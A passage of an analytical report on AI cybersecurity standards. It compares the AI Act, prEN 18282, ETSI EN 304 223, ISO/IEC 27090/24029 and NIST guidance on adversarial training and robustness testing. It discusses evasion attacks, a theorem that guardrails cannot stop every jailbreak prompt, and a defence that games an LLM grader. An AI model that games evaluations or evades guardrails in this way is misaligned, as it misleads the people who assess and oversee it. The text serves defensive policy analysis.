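The main EU law is the AI Act, whose Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a standard to support the Act, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026). A third, ETSI, has already finished a standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), which has a companion, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025).

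In October 2026, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems. Their ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. In the US, NIST has published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2) and SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls that it is adapting to AI through "control overlays".

| Document | Mentions adversarial training | Binding | Metric or pass mark | Check on conformity |
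| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | "Appropriate level", no figures | Usually the provider's own assessment |
| prEN 18282 | Open | No, still a draft | Open; has a clause on acceptance criteria | Has clauses on testing and documentation |
| EN 304 223 | No | Only on those who claim conformity or agree to it | None | Separate specification, in development in January 2026 |
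| TR 104 128 | Not in its advice on withstanding attacks or on testing | No | None in that advice | Out of scope |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Open | No, guidance | None that binds | None; it is guidance |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | No, covers assessment | Only on those who claim conformity | Properties to prove; user sets the target | Mathematical proof |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Yes, as a promising defence | No | None | None |
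| NIST SP 800-53 | No | On US federal agencies | Each organisation fills in its own | Assessment of each control |

The entries marked "open" concern texts that the standards bodies sell and show only in part for free.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include some safety components of critical infrastructure. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life cycle.

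The Act uses "robustness" differently from most research on adversarial training. Its robustness requirement, in paragraph 4, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to cope with them. Deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity in paragraph 5, which requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. So evidence that the fault classifier still works when a sensor drops out is relevant to paragraph 4 but doesn't help the supplier with paragraph 5.

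Under paragraph 5, the provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks including data poisoning and adversarial examples. Adversarial training is an obvious preventive measure, but the provider can choose another. It could also argue that evasion isn't a realistic threat to a particular system, for instance because nobody outside the utility can alter the meter readings. That might be a good argument, but the provider has to support it.

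The EU AI Act's accuracy requirement limits how much accuracy a provider can give up for robustness. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, the metrics behind it, and the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. Adversarial training usually raises robustness but lowers accuracy. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one setting of the TRADES training method gave 91.3% accuracy on clean inputs and 26.5% on adversarial ones, while another gave 81.7% and 50.6%. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and robustness but gives no rule for choosing between two such models.

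The choice depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. The second model makes 9.6 more errors per 100 ordinary inputs and 24.1 fewer per 100 attacked ones. If q is the share of inputs under attack, and an error under attack costs c times as much as an ordinary error, the second model is better when:

$$24.1\,c\,q > 9.6\,(1-q)$$

If an error under attack does as much harm as an ordinary error (c = 1), more than 28% of all inputs would have to be under attack, which is far-fetched for a power grid. If it does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. These numbers come from results on small photographs, so they don't apply to any real grid model. But a provider that calls its level of robustness "appropriate" is making implicit assumptions about q and c, and an operator could reasonably ask what they are.

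For most kinds of high-risk system, including those in critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. It must keep technical documentation that includes the metrics it used for robustness, along with dated and signed test reports. An authority that asks for these documents can see which attack the provider ran, but there is no legal minimum to compare the result with. The Act asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which would help authorities assess such results.

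### The draft European standard

The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 at the Commission's request, to support Article 15(5). BSI, the British standards body, lists the original proposal, which drew on a May 2022 draft of that request and the March 2024 text of the Act. The draft standard's scope repeats the Act's list of attacks almost word for word. CEN-CENELEC add that the document "provides objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given goal, a promise the Act doesn't make. If the standard does this for evasion attacks, it will come closer to setting a level of rigour than anything else in the table.

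The contents list shows where such criteria could be. Clause 10.3 covers evasion attacks, with separate parts on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling them. Clause 11.5 covers adversarial testing, including identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and deciding what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. That assumption could matter a lot, because the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues did far better against black-box attacks than against white-box ones. A standard that let the provider assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model would be much easier to meet. Clause 11.9 is titled "Acceptance criteria".

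The free preview of the draft ends partway through the definitions, before any of these clauses. Anyone planning to rely on them will need the full text, which the German standards body sells from €149.80.

In the contents list, clause 11.9, the two clauses before it and the main clause after it all begin on page 39, so the acceptance criteria for every type of attack must fit in less than a page. That is too short for separate pass marks for image classifiers, language models and models of industrial signals. The clause most likely leaves providers to set and justify their own criteria, though it could also contain a short general rule. Clause 10.6, on threats to generative models, is not much longer.

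The preview does show the definitions, which leave the size of an attack open. The draft says an adversarial example contains a "small perturbation" but gives no measure or limit for its size. On its own, this definition might exclude the phishing pages described earlier, whose makers had cropped and masked whole images. But the draft also defines model evasion as an attack that can alter the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, without requiring the change to be small. A tester could probably use either definition to justify attacks outside an ε-ball.

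The introduction sets out four principles for applying the document, and the third weakens any requirement that follows. Because AI security techniques are more mature for some types of system than others, a provider may use alternative measures where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies this in the technical documentation. The rule is reasonable because a developer can't run PGD in the usual way on a decision tree, which has almost no useful gradients, and a small supplier couldn't afford to train an attacker like GPT-Red.

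The same rule would also help a provider who doesn't want to pay for the training. If clause 10.3 turned out to require multi-step adversarial training, a provider could write that the extra computation was out of reach, and the introduction sets no threshold for that claim. An assessor could still challenge it for a small classifier, because Wong and colleagues greatly reduced the computing time for seven-step training, but this depends largely on someone competent reading the provider's justification.

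The fourth principle is that the document offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. Its aim is proportionate mitigation, based on evidence and "in line with the state of the art". The state of the art changes over time, as the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017 shows.

The draft has no legal effect yet. CEN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* is catalogued as a draft, and the committee may still change the text in response to comments. The Serbian standards body, ISS (2026), lists a 12-week ballot that opened on 7 May and would have ended on 30 July. Comments on the German edition, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), closed on 15 July. Publication alone wouldn't create a presumption of conformity with the Act, and the ISS entry doesn't mark the standard as harmonised. Until the Official Journal cites the standard, a provider has to demonstrate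 compliance with paragraph 5 without that presumption.

### The ETSI baseline

ETSI adopted EN 304 223 as a European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. According to the public-sector news service WiredGov, it builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from the UK and US cybersecurity agencies. Its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation, so the standard doesn't appear to give a supplier any presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It binds a supplier who claims to conform to it, or whose customer puts it in a contract.

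The standard has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. The most relevant provision here is 5.1.2-2, under the second principle, which requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems are designed and built to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", unexpected inputs and system failure. It is a "shall" clause, and its wording on attacks is the strongest in any document in the table.

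The provision is also very hard to apply, because the standard doesn't define "withstand". If it means that no attack succeeds, then no leading image classifier conforms, since even the best CIFAR-10 model gets a quarter of its inputs wrong under attack at the usual budget. If it means that the model still works reasonably well against some attack, the undefended fault classifier might conform, since it scored 63.1% against the weaker of the two attacks discussed earlier. A supplier and a buyer could therefore disagree about whether a product meets the provision.

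The provision covers more than evasion. ETSI defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, so a model with excellent adversarial training could still fail to comply. Because the duty concerns the whole system, a developer could meet it without changing the model, for example by restricting who can send it inputs or by having an engineer confirm each result. This may be the better solution for a model that only advises a repair crew, but the buyer then has to test the whole system, since the model's robust accuracy doesn't measure how well those other defences work.

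Other provisions affect how much protection a system ends up with:

- Developers and operators shall analyse threats. The standard recommends that this cover AI-specific attacks, and gives data poisoning and two attacks on the privacy of training data as examples. Evasion isn't among them.
- Operators shall choose controls in light of several considerations, including cost and their own tolerance for risk. Two utilities could therefore run the same classifier with very different protection, and both could conform.
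- Developers shall test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and operators shall test again before deployment. Independent testers are only a recommendation.
- Anyone planning to use a released model shall re-run evaluations on it. This is helpful for a utility, which can't simply file the supplier's report, but the standard doesn't specify which evaluations. A check of clean accuracy might be enough.
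- Developers should treat a major update as a new model and test it again. As this is a recommendation, a supplier could skip it, even though Rice and colleagues showed that further training alone can take several points off a model's robust accuracy.

Developers must also keep an audit trail for their models and data sets. The recommended documentation includes the sources of training data, the limits of the system and the ways it may fail. The list omits the attack used in training, its budget and its number of steps, so a buyer who wants these has to ask for them separately.

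### The guide and the missing test

In its guide, ETSI explains each provision with four hypothetical cases: a chatbot, a machine-learning fraud detector, a large language-model platform, and a small organisation that releases an open model. The fraud detector is the closest to a grid classifier. For provision 5.1.2-2, ETSI advises developers to model the threats, choose standard controls, and link each control to test cases that show whether it works. ETSI says the fraud detector should have controls against evasion and refers its developer to an outside catalogue for ideas, but doesn't specify how strong the controls should be.

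The advice on testing is a bit more specific. The fraud detector's developer should run evasion attacks before deployment and include them in penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system. In one example, the developer tells its customers that the detector is easier to evade when a payment goes to a vendor the user has paid before. An average over all payments would hide this. A supplier of the fault classifier could likewise report robust accuracy for each zone and type of fault.

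Adversarial training doesn't come up in any of this advice. The closest example is under a different provision, on preventing reverse-engineering of a model, where the small organisation asks its community to write adversarial queries, then patches and retrains the model to fix the weaknesses they find. This is a round of fine-tuning on collected attacks, which Nasr and colleagues found to be a weak defence against attackers who adapt.

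The same passage suggests ART, a free software library of attacks, for building the tests. The passage gives no version or settings, although Cinà and colleagues found that the improved PGD attack was much weaker in ART than in another library. A developer could therefore follow the guide carefully and still overstate the model's robustness.

For more detail on testing, the guide refers to another technical report, ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024). The report covers a wide range of attacks, including Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack. Its chapter on "test adequacy criteria" gives ways to judge the tests themselves, not a pass mark for the system. One criterion is neuron coverage, which usually means the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold.

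Coverage measures how much of the network the tests exercised, so it can be high even if the network resists no attacks. If ordinary, unaltered faults activated every neuron in the fault classifier, coverage would be 100% before anyone had run an attack, and robust accuracy at ε = 0.04 would still be 16.0%. Coverage could help an assessor notice that a test set was too narrow, but it would be a poor acceptance criterion for robustness.

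Neither report settles how to check conformity with provision 5.1.2-2, and the guide explicitly leaves verification out of its scope. ETSI covers verification in a separate specification on conformance assessment, TS 104 216. The standard describes this specification in the present tense, as guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions, but WiredGov reported in January 2026, after the standard came out, that the specification was still in development. It isn't clear whether ETSI has published it since, or what test it sets for this provision.

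If that test only requires the assessor to confirm that the developer wrote a threat model and ran some attacks, a model with any score can pass. If the specification names an attack, a budget and a minimum score, a buyer can enforce "withstand". An operator who wants to cite EN 304 223 in a contract should first check whether TS 104 216 has been published and, if it hasn't, define "withstand" in the contract itself. Even a published version may not bind the supplier automatically, because EN 304 223 lists it only as a reference that isn't required for conformity.

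### The ISO and IEC documents

ISO/IEC 27090 gives organisations guidance on security threats to AI systems, including how to detect and mitigate them. According to CEN-CENELEC, the European committee used an earlier draft as the source for its own definition of data poisoning, so the two documents should be fairly consistent in their terms. ISO/IEC 27090 sets no requirements, so a supplier could ignore any recommendation in it to use adversarial training without breaching it, though such a recommendation would be useful to a developer looking for defences.

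The ISO/IEC 24029 series is more technical. Part 1, from 2021, is a report that surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, from 2023, is a full standard on using formal methods, meaning methods that prove a property mathematically. The interval bounds in the previous section are one example. Part 2 deals with four kinds of property:

- Stability is whether the output stays the same, or close enough, over a given set of inputs.
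- Sensitivity is how much the output changes as the input changes.
- Relevance is how much each part of the input contributes to the output.
- Reachability is whether a network that acts repeatedly in some environment can end up in a particular state, such as an unsafe one.

Certified robustness is a form of stability. The assessor must first define the set of inputs, and the result depends on that choice. The two-feature classifier from earlier is provably stable for its example input at ε = 0.2 but not at ε = 0.3. Both assessments use the method correctly, and the standard doesn't specify which ε a product must meet.

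This standard is still useful for a small industrial model. An operator could cite Part 2 for the method, then add its own budget, in volts, and the minimum share of inputs that must have a proof. The standard would be much less practical for a large model, because of the limits of certification described in the previous section. It also covers only the finished network, so it can't show whether the developer used adversarial training or got the same stability another way.

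### The NIST documents

The NIST taxonomy is the only document in the table that clearly names adversarial training and recommends it. ETSI cites an earlier edition as background reading for threat analysis, but not under the principles containing the duties to withstand attacks and to test, where a recommendation about training would be more useful. NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, in November 2026, but a buyer can't yet enforce anything in it because it is a draft and follows a voluntary taxonomy.

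The control overlays are based on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use for their information systems. An overlay picks out the controls that matter for one type of system and adapts them. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for AI developers and one for predictive models, which would suit the fault classifier.

Many controls in the catalogue contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, one enhancement to the developer testing control requires the developer to carry out penetration testing with a breadth and depth ("level of rigor") that the organisation defines. For the fault classifier, an operator could specify AutoAttack-style tests at a stated budget, followed by two weeks of adaptive attacks from an independent team. An AI overlay could supply default values, giving agencies a common starting point.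 Even with the blank filled in, the control would set the rigour of the testing rather than of the training.

### Where they agree, and whether any sets a level

Article 15, the two European standards and NIST's guidance all treat attacks on AI systems as a risk for the provider or operator to manage. They call for broadly the same sequence of work: identifying the threats, choosing suitable defences, testing the system and keeping records. They leave a lot to the provider's judgement, and the standards explicitly allow some risk to remain. An operator can therefore expect any serious supplier to have a threat model, a test report and reasons for its choice of defences, and can ask to see them.

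Article 15, EN 304 223 and the NIST taxonomy do not set a level of rigour for adversarial training. None of them specifies an inner attack, a number of steps, a perturbation budget, a range of attacks to cover or a minimum robust accuracy. ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines precise properties but leaves the target to the user.

The claim is less certain for prEN 18282 and ETSI's TS 104 216. Clause 11.9 of prEN 18282 could contain a pass mark, although the clause is probably too short for a detailed one, and TS 104 216 could define a test for "withstand". Either would be important, but it would probably set a performance requirement, which a supplier could meet with a specialised network design or a noisy, smoothed classifier, without training on adversarial examples. To set a level of training rigour, a document would also have to cover how the developer trained the model, and nothing in prEN 18282's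 contents list suggests a clause on that.

The best argument against the claim is that "state of the art" could indirectly set a minimum. CEN-CENELEC use the phrase in the introduction to their draft, and an assessor could interpret it from published research. Single-step training from the original input, with no check for catastrophic overfitting, would then be hard to defend, given the collapse that Wong and colleagues reported in 2020. This interpretation would rule out some clearly inadequate training, but it wouldn't settle whether seven steps are enough or which ε is right for a voltage reading, and two competent assessors could still disagree.

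## Why no level of rigour has been agreed

Two assessors who disagree about ε for a voltage reading have no shared rule for settling the disagreement. Image researchers have such a rule, but the reason they could agree on it doesn't apply to most other kinds of model.

### Threat models don't transfer

An attack on an image classifier is only interesting if the image's correct label stays the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that replacing a cat with a dog wouldn't count. Researchers needed a rule for which changes preserve the label, and a small limit on pixel changes was a workable approximation that let them compare defences on equal terms.

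Jailbreaks, as the section on language models explained, have no original input to stay close to. Sensor and network data do, but their features depend on each other. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about systems that detect network intrusions. If an attacker changes the number of packets in a connection and their average size, the total number of bytes has to change to match, yet an ε-ball lets all three vary independently. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already noted that it was unclear how the standard threat model applied outside image research. The grid papers discussed earlier still use budgets that can't be compared with each other.

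No single attack budget can cover every AI system, but a standard can specify how to write a threat model and leave the numbers to each sector. Engineers can set a budget for fault classifiers on distribution networks because they know how accurate a voltage meter is and which readings the network can produce. Rando and colleagues accept that even for text, success is often clear in a prompt injection, because the agent either sent the email or didn't. They also report the opposing view that researchers could have set artificial limits for text, such as jailbreaks with a fixed-length prefix, but mostly preferred to study attackers without limits. So the lack of a common budget for text is partly a choice.

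### Test results expire

A model's measured robustness can fall when someone finds a better attack, even if the model has not changed. In the best-known example, Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 peer-reviewed defences. The model can also change after the test. Rando and colleagues note that companies silently update the models they host, so a buyer may not be using the version the assessor tested. NIST's taxonomy describes evaluations as measuring vulnerability at a particular moment, and adds that they may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could do.

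In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical result that appears to make this problem permanent. The paper is by Apostol Vassilev, the first author of the taxonomy. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a chatbot or agent that takes text prompts, and a policy Π that blocks some of them. He represents the guardrails, meaning all the rules and filters that enforce the policy, as a checker C. The checker is given a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and it can verify the proof. The theorem is:

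$$\text{For every checker } C_\Pi \text{ there is a truth } T_\Pi \text{ such that } C_\Pi(T_\Pi,p)\neq 1 \text{ for all } p.$$

In other words, whatever the checker, there is some truth it can never verify. This is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. The proof follows a 1974 argument by Gregory Chaitin:

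1. Pick a large number n. For a blocked prompt x, let T be the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n".
2. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because an attacker can always add harmless text to one to make a longer one. Only finitely many algorithms have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. So T is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Write an algorithm that searches through all blocked prompts and all proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
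4. This algorithm has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For large n, its total length is less than n.
5. If it ever output a prompt, a short algorithm would have produced something that only long algorithms can produce. It therefore never finds a proof that the checker accepts, even though T is often true.

This version assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. A second theorem extends the claim to real systems, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once (their context window).

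Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and says in NIST's announcement that no finite collection of guardrails can stop every such prompt. His proof doesn't fully support this. The truth that the checker can't verify concerns the length of algorithms, not whether a prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof. A guardrail can also reject whatever it can't verify. A system that accepted only five fixed commands would give an attacker very few options, though it would be useless as a chatbot. The conclusion therefore seems to need another assumption, such as that the system has to accept a wide range of ordinary language.

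It is still a reasonable conclusion about chatbots, for more practical reasons. Vassilev notes that language is ambiguous and that nobody has the resources to test every string that fits in a modern context window. The taxonomy cites a separate result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour.

Even if the conclusion is right, a standard could still set a fixed pass mark. The conclusion establishes that a successful prompt exists, but not how to find one, how often attacks would succeed or what resources they would need. No agent could meet a clause requiring it to withstand every possible prompt, but one could meet a clause allowing a named team to succeed in at most 2% of test scenarios in two weeks, because a model can pass that test and still have undiscovered weaknesses. The same model might fail next year against a team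 that knows more, so the result should be dated and valid only for a limited time.

Vassilev's own recommendations are consistent with this. He wants developers to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack gets through. The aim is to make a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. The taxonomy also says that testing before deployment is still valuable despite the theoretical limits, although organisations may need other protections as well.

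The theorem has little bearing on the fault classifier, which takes 48 numbers and contains no forbidden information to extract. A new attack can't overturn a certificate. Tests that use attacks can also remain useful for a long time on well-studied problems. AutoAttack dates from 2020 and was still a standard tool for image classifiers in 2026.

### Effort is not outcome

Because test results expire, a standard could prescribe the training instead. But the same amount of training can produce very different models. Wong and colleagues found that one classifier trained with single-step attacks was fairly robust, while another had no robustness. Requiring a minimum number of attack steps would exclude some careless training, but a supplier could meet the requirement with a model that barely resists attack.

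A rule based on test scores encourages suppliers to train their models for the test. Suppose the attacks in a published test make up a fifth of those that real attackers try. A supplier trains a model on them until it resists 99%, but it resists only half of the other attacks. The model then resists about 60% of real attacks overall.

With language models, a supplier can even get a good score because of the grader's mistakes. Rando and colleagues describe a defence that checks the model's outputs with a filter similar to the language model that grades the test. The filter blocks what the grader would have marked as harmful, so the defence can score almost perfectly while still letting through harmful text that the grader doesn't recognise.

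These problems are a good reason to require both kinds of evidence, since neither would be enough alone. A fresh test, which the supplier hasn't seen, shows how the model performs. The training records show which attacks the supplier used, so an assessor can tell whether a high score came from training on attacks very similar to those in the test. But fresh tests cost money each time. NIST's taxonomy says that a defence should be judged partly by how it handles unforeseen attacks, but that testing for this is difficult and slow. These constraints limit how often a standard can require fresh tests.

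### One threshold can't suit every use

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) compares two hypothetical self-driving systems. One crashes once in a million miles under normal conditions, while the other is harder to fool but crashes once in 100,000 miles, ten times as often. Even if the second system stopped every attack, it would be safer only if attacks caused more than nine extra crashes per million miles in the first. A developer who thinks attacks are unlikely should choose the first system, and if the developer is right, a standard that required the second would cause more crashes.

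The choice is harder when the model is meant to detect attackers. Hoffman describes a system that looks for malware communicating with the attackers who control it. Training the system on disguised traffic might make it worse at spotting ordinary malware traffic, which an infrastructure operator probably sees much more often.

The computation needed for adversarial training also varies, and may become prohibitive for models that take several types of input, according to NIST's taxonomy. A model that combines voltages, weather data and camera images has seven combinations of inputs that an attacker could alter, and a model with five types of input has 31. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs on small devices, can also reduce robustness, according to the same document. A supplier's full model might therefore meet a threshold that the version installed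 in a substation does not.

All this counts against a universal minimum score, but a standard can still exclude some models. NIST recommends comparing models by plotting their accuracy against their robustness. If one model is better on both measures, there is rarely a good reason to buy the other. If each is better on one measure, there is usually no mathematically best choice. A sector could decide once, for each type of use, how to weigh accuracy against robustness, instead of leaving every supplier to decide.

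Regulators can also require expensive methods. According to the taxonomy, formal verification is very expensive in fields such as avionics, and developers use it mainly where regulations demand it.

### Whether most systems need robust models

A more basic objection is that most organisations should spend their money on something else. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued this in 2025 with a simple cost model. An ordinary model has accuracy A, and a robust one has accuracy A − z. A share p of inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model works, while the robust model is no less accurate under attack than usual. Both assumptions favour the robust model. If training costs nothing extra, the largest loss of accuracy worth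 accepting is:

$$z=\frac{p\,A\,c_a}{(1-p)\,c_n+p\,c_a}$$

In their example, A is 95%, 1% of inputs are attacks, and both kinds of error cost the same. The robust model is then worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. But the answer depends heavily on the costs, as these further calculations for A = 95% show:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack error, relative to an ordinary one | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
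| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 100 | 48 points |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.94 points |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8.6 points |

Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it.

They also say that training a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. That seems too high for small classifiers. In Wong and colleagues' timings, seven-step training took about eight times as long as ordinary training, and either would be quick for a model the size of the fault classifier.

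Raff and colleagues argue more persuasively that organisations often have cheaper ways to stop an attack, such as restricting who gets predictions from the model, adding rules written by people, or retraining regularly so that an attacker's work goes out of date. In one of the paper's eight case studies, criminals stole $77 million from a Chinese government tax system by using stolen photos and deepfakes to get past facial recognition. Requiring people to register in person and giving them a cryptographic key, as Raff and colleagues suggest, would have helped more than a robust face classifier.

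Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of how attackers behave. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also describe Facebook's spam detection, where an attacker must pass several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom.

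Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the working method that takes the least money and effort, and that researchers measure both badly. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how much effort an attack took. Among 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

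Other work supports part of this. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that such attacks work less well against real cloud services than research papers suggest. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

However, the lack of known incidents is fairly weak evidence. A victim may never discover that someone deliberately caused a wrong prediction, and a utility that did find out might not report it publicly. Apruzzese and colleagues say of their main claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)". An attacker also does not need gradients to search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes, keep the best and repeat, which is much the same strategy as a gradient-based attack.

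Raff and colleagues don't claim that nobody needs robust models. They recommend them, after a risk assessment and alongside other protections, for organisations that meet any of these conditions:

- A successful attack would bring a high reward, as it would at a bank.
- The organisation supplies models that other companies build into their products.
- It is a government body or supplies one, because its adversaries include states with enormous resources.

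Raff and colleagues also found robust methods most useful after a data theft, or when attackers can take apart a copy of the product. Researchers took apart the antivirus program Cylance and learned which strings to add to malware to make it look harmless. Raff and colleagues want other companies to include robustness in their long-term plans too, because attacking the model becomes the easiest option as ordinary security improves.

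Many infrastructure operators probably meet at least one of these conditions. Hoffman argues that strategic rivals will try to infiltrate the development of machine-learning defences, either to reverse-engineer them or to corrupt their training data. Raff and colleagues rated white-box attacks as impractical because attackers lack inside knowledge, but rivals who succeeded in infiltrating would have it.

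A state may also attack only once, at a time it chooses, which makes p hard to estimate. Raff and colleagues suggest checking random predictions to see how common attacks are. This would work for steady fraud, but at a utility the checks would find nothing until the day of the attack.

Capable attackers still have other options. Raff and colleagues point out that someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan could more easily change the patient's record. Similarly, an attacker who controls a utility's network may be able to open circuit breakers directly, in which case a robust fault classifier wouldn't help much. The classifier would help more if the attacker could alter field measurements but couldn't send commands. The objection is strong against a duty on every company that uses machine learning, but much weaker for infrastructure, where the value of robustness depends on what each model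 controls and who can reach its inputs.

### Committees are slow

ISO and IEC started work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a practitioner's guide to the standard. Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 27090* shows that voting on the committee draft closed in March 2024. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) gives July 2025 as the end of the public enquiry on the next draft. The text reached the final-draft stage in March 2026, and ISO and IEC published it on 14 October. OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026, so any detailed advice in the standard on training language models against attacks could have been out of date by the time it was published.

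The same practitioner, in ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, says an ISO standard takes three years or more, while AI risks and controls change daily. But he also says the slow process produces documents that many parties can accept, and that ISO then improves them over time, so the best become a stable basis for a market.

But slowness doesn't explain why this standard has no pass mark. The 2024 draft was already labelled as guidance, so the committee wasn't working towards a required level. Four years is also less time than AutoAttack has been in use. A committee could put the lasting parts, such as how to state a threat model and report a test, in the standard, and keep the list of attacks and the scores in a separate document that experts update more often.

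### What remains possible

A standard could be pointless for a particular system if nobody can describe what an attacker could do, or if attacking the model would never be worthwhile. The other objections affect what the standard contains and how often someone has to revise it.

Engineers can express an attacker's options against the fault classifier in volts, and the model is small enough for them to prove its robustness as well as test it. A fixed minimum score looks feasible once an operator has established that someone could gain from misleading the classifier. A minimum score for the email agent would need to be based on tests with new attacks and have an expiry date, and the operator would have to plan for some attacks succeeding.

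Committees that write for AI in general can't make these distinctions in much detail. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) lists the new standard as applicable to organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI. A level of rigour strict enough for a power grid would be excessive for many of them, so a level that suited them all would probably be too low for the grid. The main reason that no level exists may be that the existing documents cover too many different systems to set one, and no sector has yet agreed on its own.

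## Ways to measure how rigorous the training was

To agree on its own level of rigour, a sector would need a scale. Robust accuracy and canary audits measure the finished model, and very different amounts of training can produce the same result. A scale for the training itself could use a record of what the developer did, the cost of training compared with the cost of an attack, or the strength of the attackers the model has faced.

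### Process records

The simplest option is to write down how the training was done. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes adding security information to the model card, a short description of a model and its intended uses, and to the datasheet, which does the same for a data set. Developers already use both.

The model card would get a new section on the risk of attack, the sources of the data, defences built into the model, limits on queries, and the results of security tests. The datasheet would get four questions, including whether the developer took measures, such as adversarial training, against adversarial attacks.

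The table compares this with a fuller record for an imaginary fault classifier:

| Item | Example entry | In Appel's proposal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner attack | PGD from a random start | No |
| Steps | Ten steps of 0.01 | No |
| Budget | ℓ∞, 0.04 per feature | No |
| Data | 5,000 simulated faults, with the simulator's version | Yes, the sources |
| Compute | Ten minutes on one graphics processor | No |
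| Checkpoint rule | Best robust accuracy on 500 held-out faults | No |

So the proposal covers one of the six items. A developer could volunteer some of the others, because existing model cards have a place for training algorithms and parameters. Appel wants developers to state the method and degree of defences such as pruning, which removes parts of a network, but they only have to state whether they did adversarial training.

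Answering "yes" to that question proves very little. The developer of a one-step model with 0.00% accuracy under PGD could truthfully answer "yes". So could Meyers, who in one experiment repeatedly attacked some older kinds of classifier, labelled the altered inputs "malicious" and added them to the training data (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, doctoral thesis, Umeå University, 2025). The average error on ordinary inputs rose from 0.02% to roughly 50%.

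An assessor with the training code and logs could check all six items. For a small model, they could also resume training from a saved checkpoint, run it for one epoch, and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The record should include a digital fingerprint of the final weights, because otherwise the supplier could document one model and sell another.

A supplier can make weak training look rigorous in a process record without lying, for instance by listing ten attack steps without saying how small they are. Honest mistakes may be more common than such tricks. Appel warns that the person filling in the form may not have the information it asks for, and cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of four common types of attack. Exporting the settings directly from the training script would avoid some of these errors.

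Appel also warns that a public record could help attackers. A supplier could reduce this risk by showing the full record only to buyers and assessors, in confidence.

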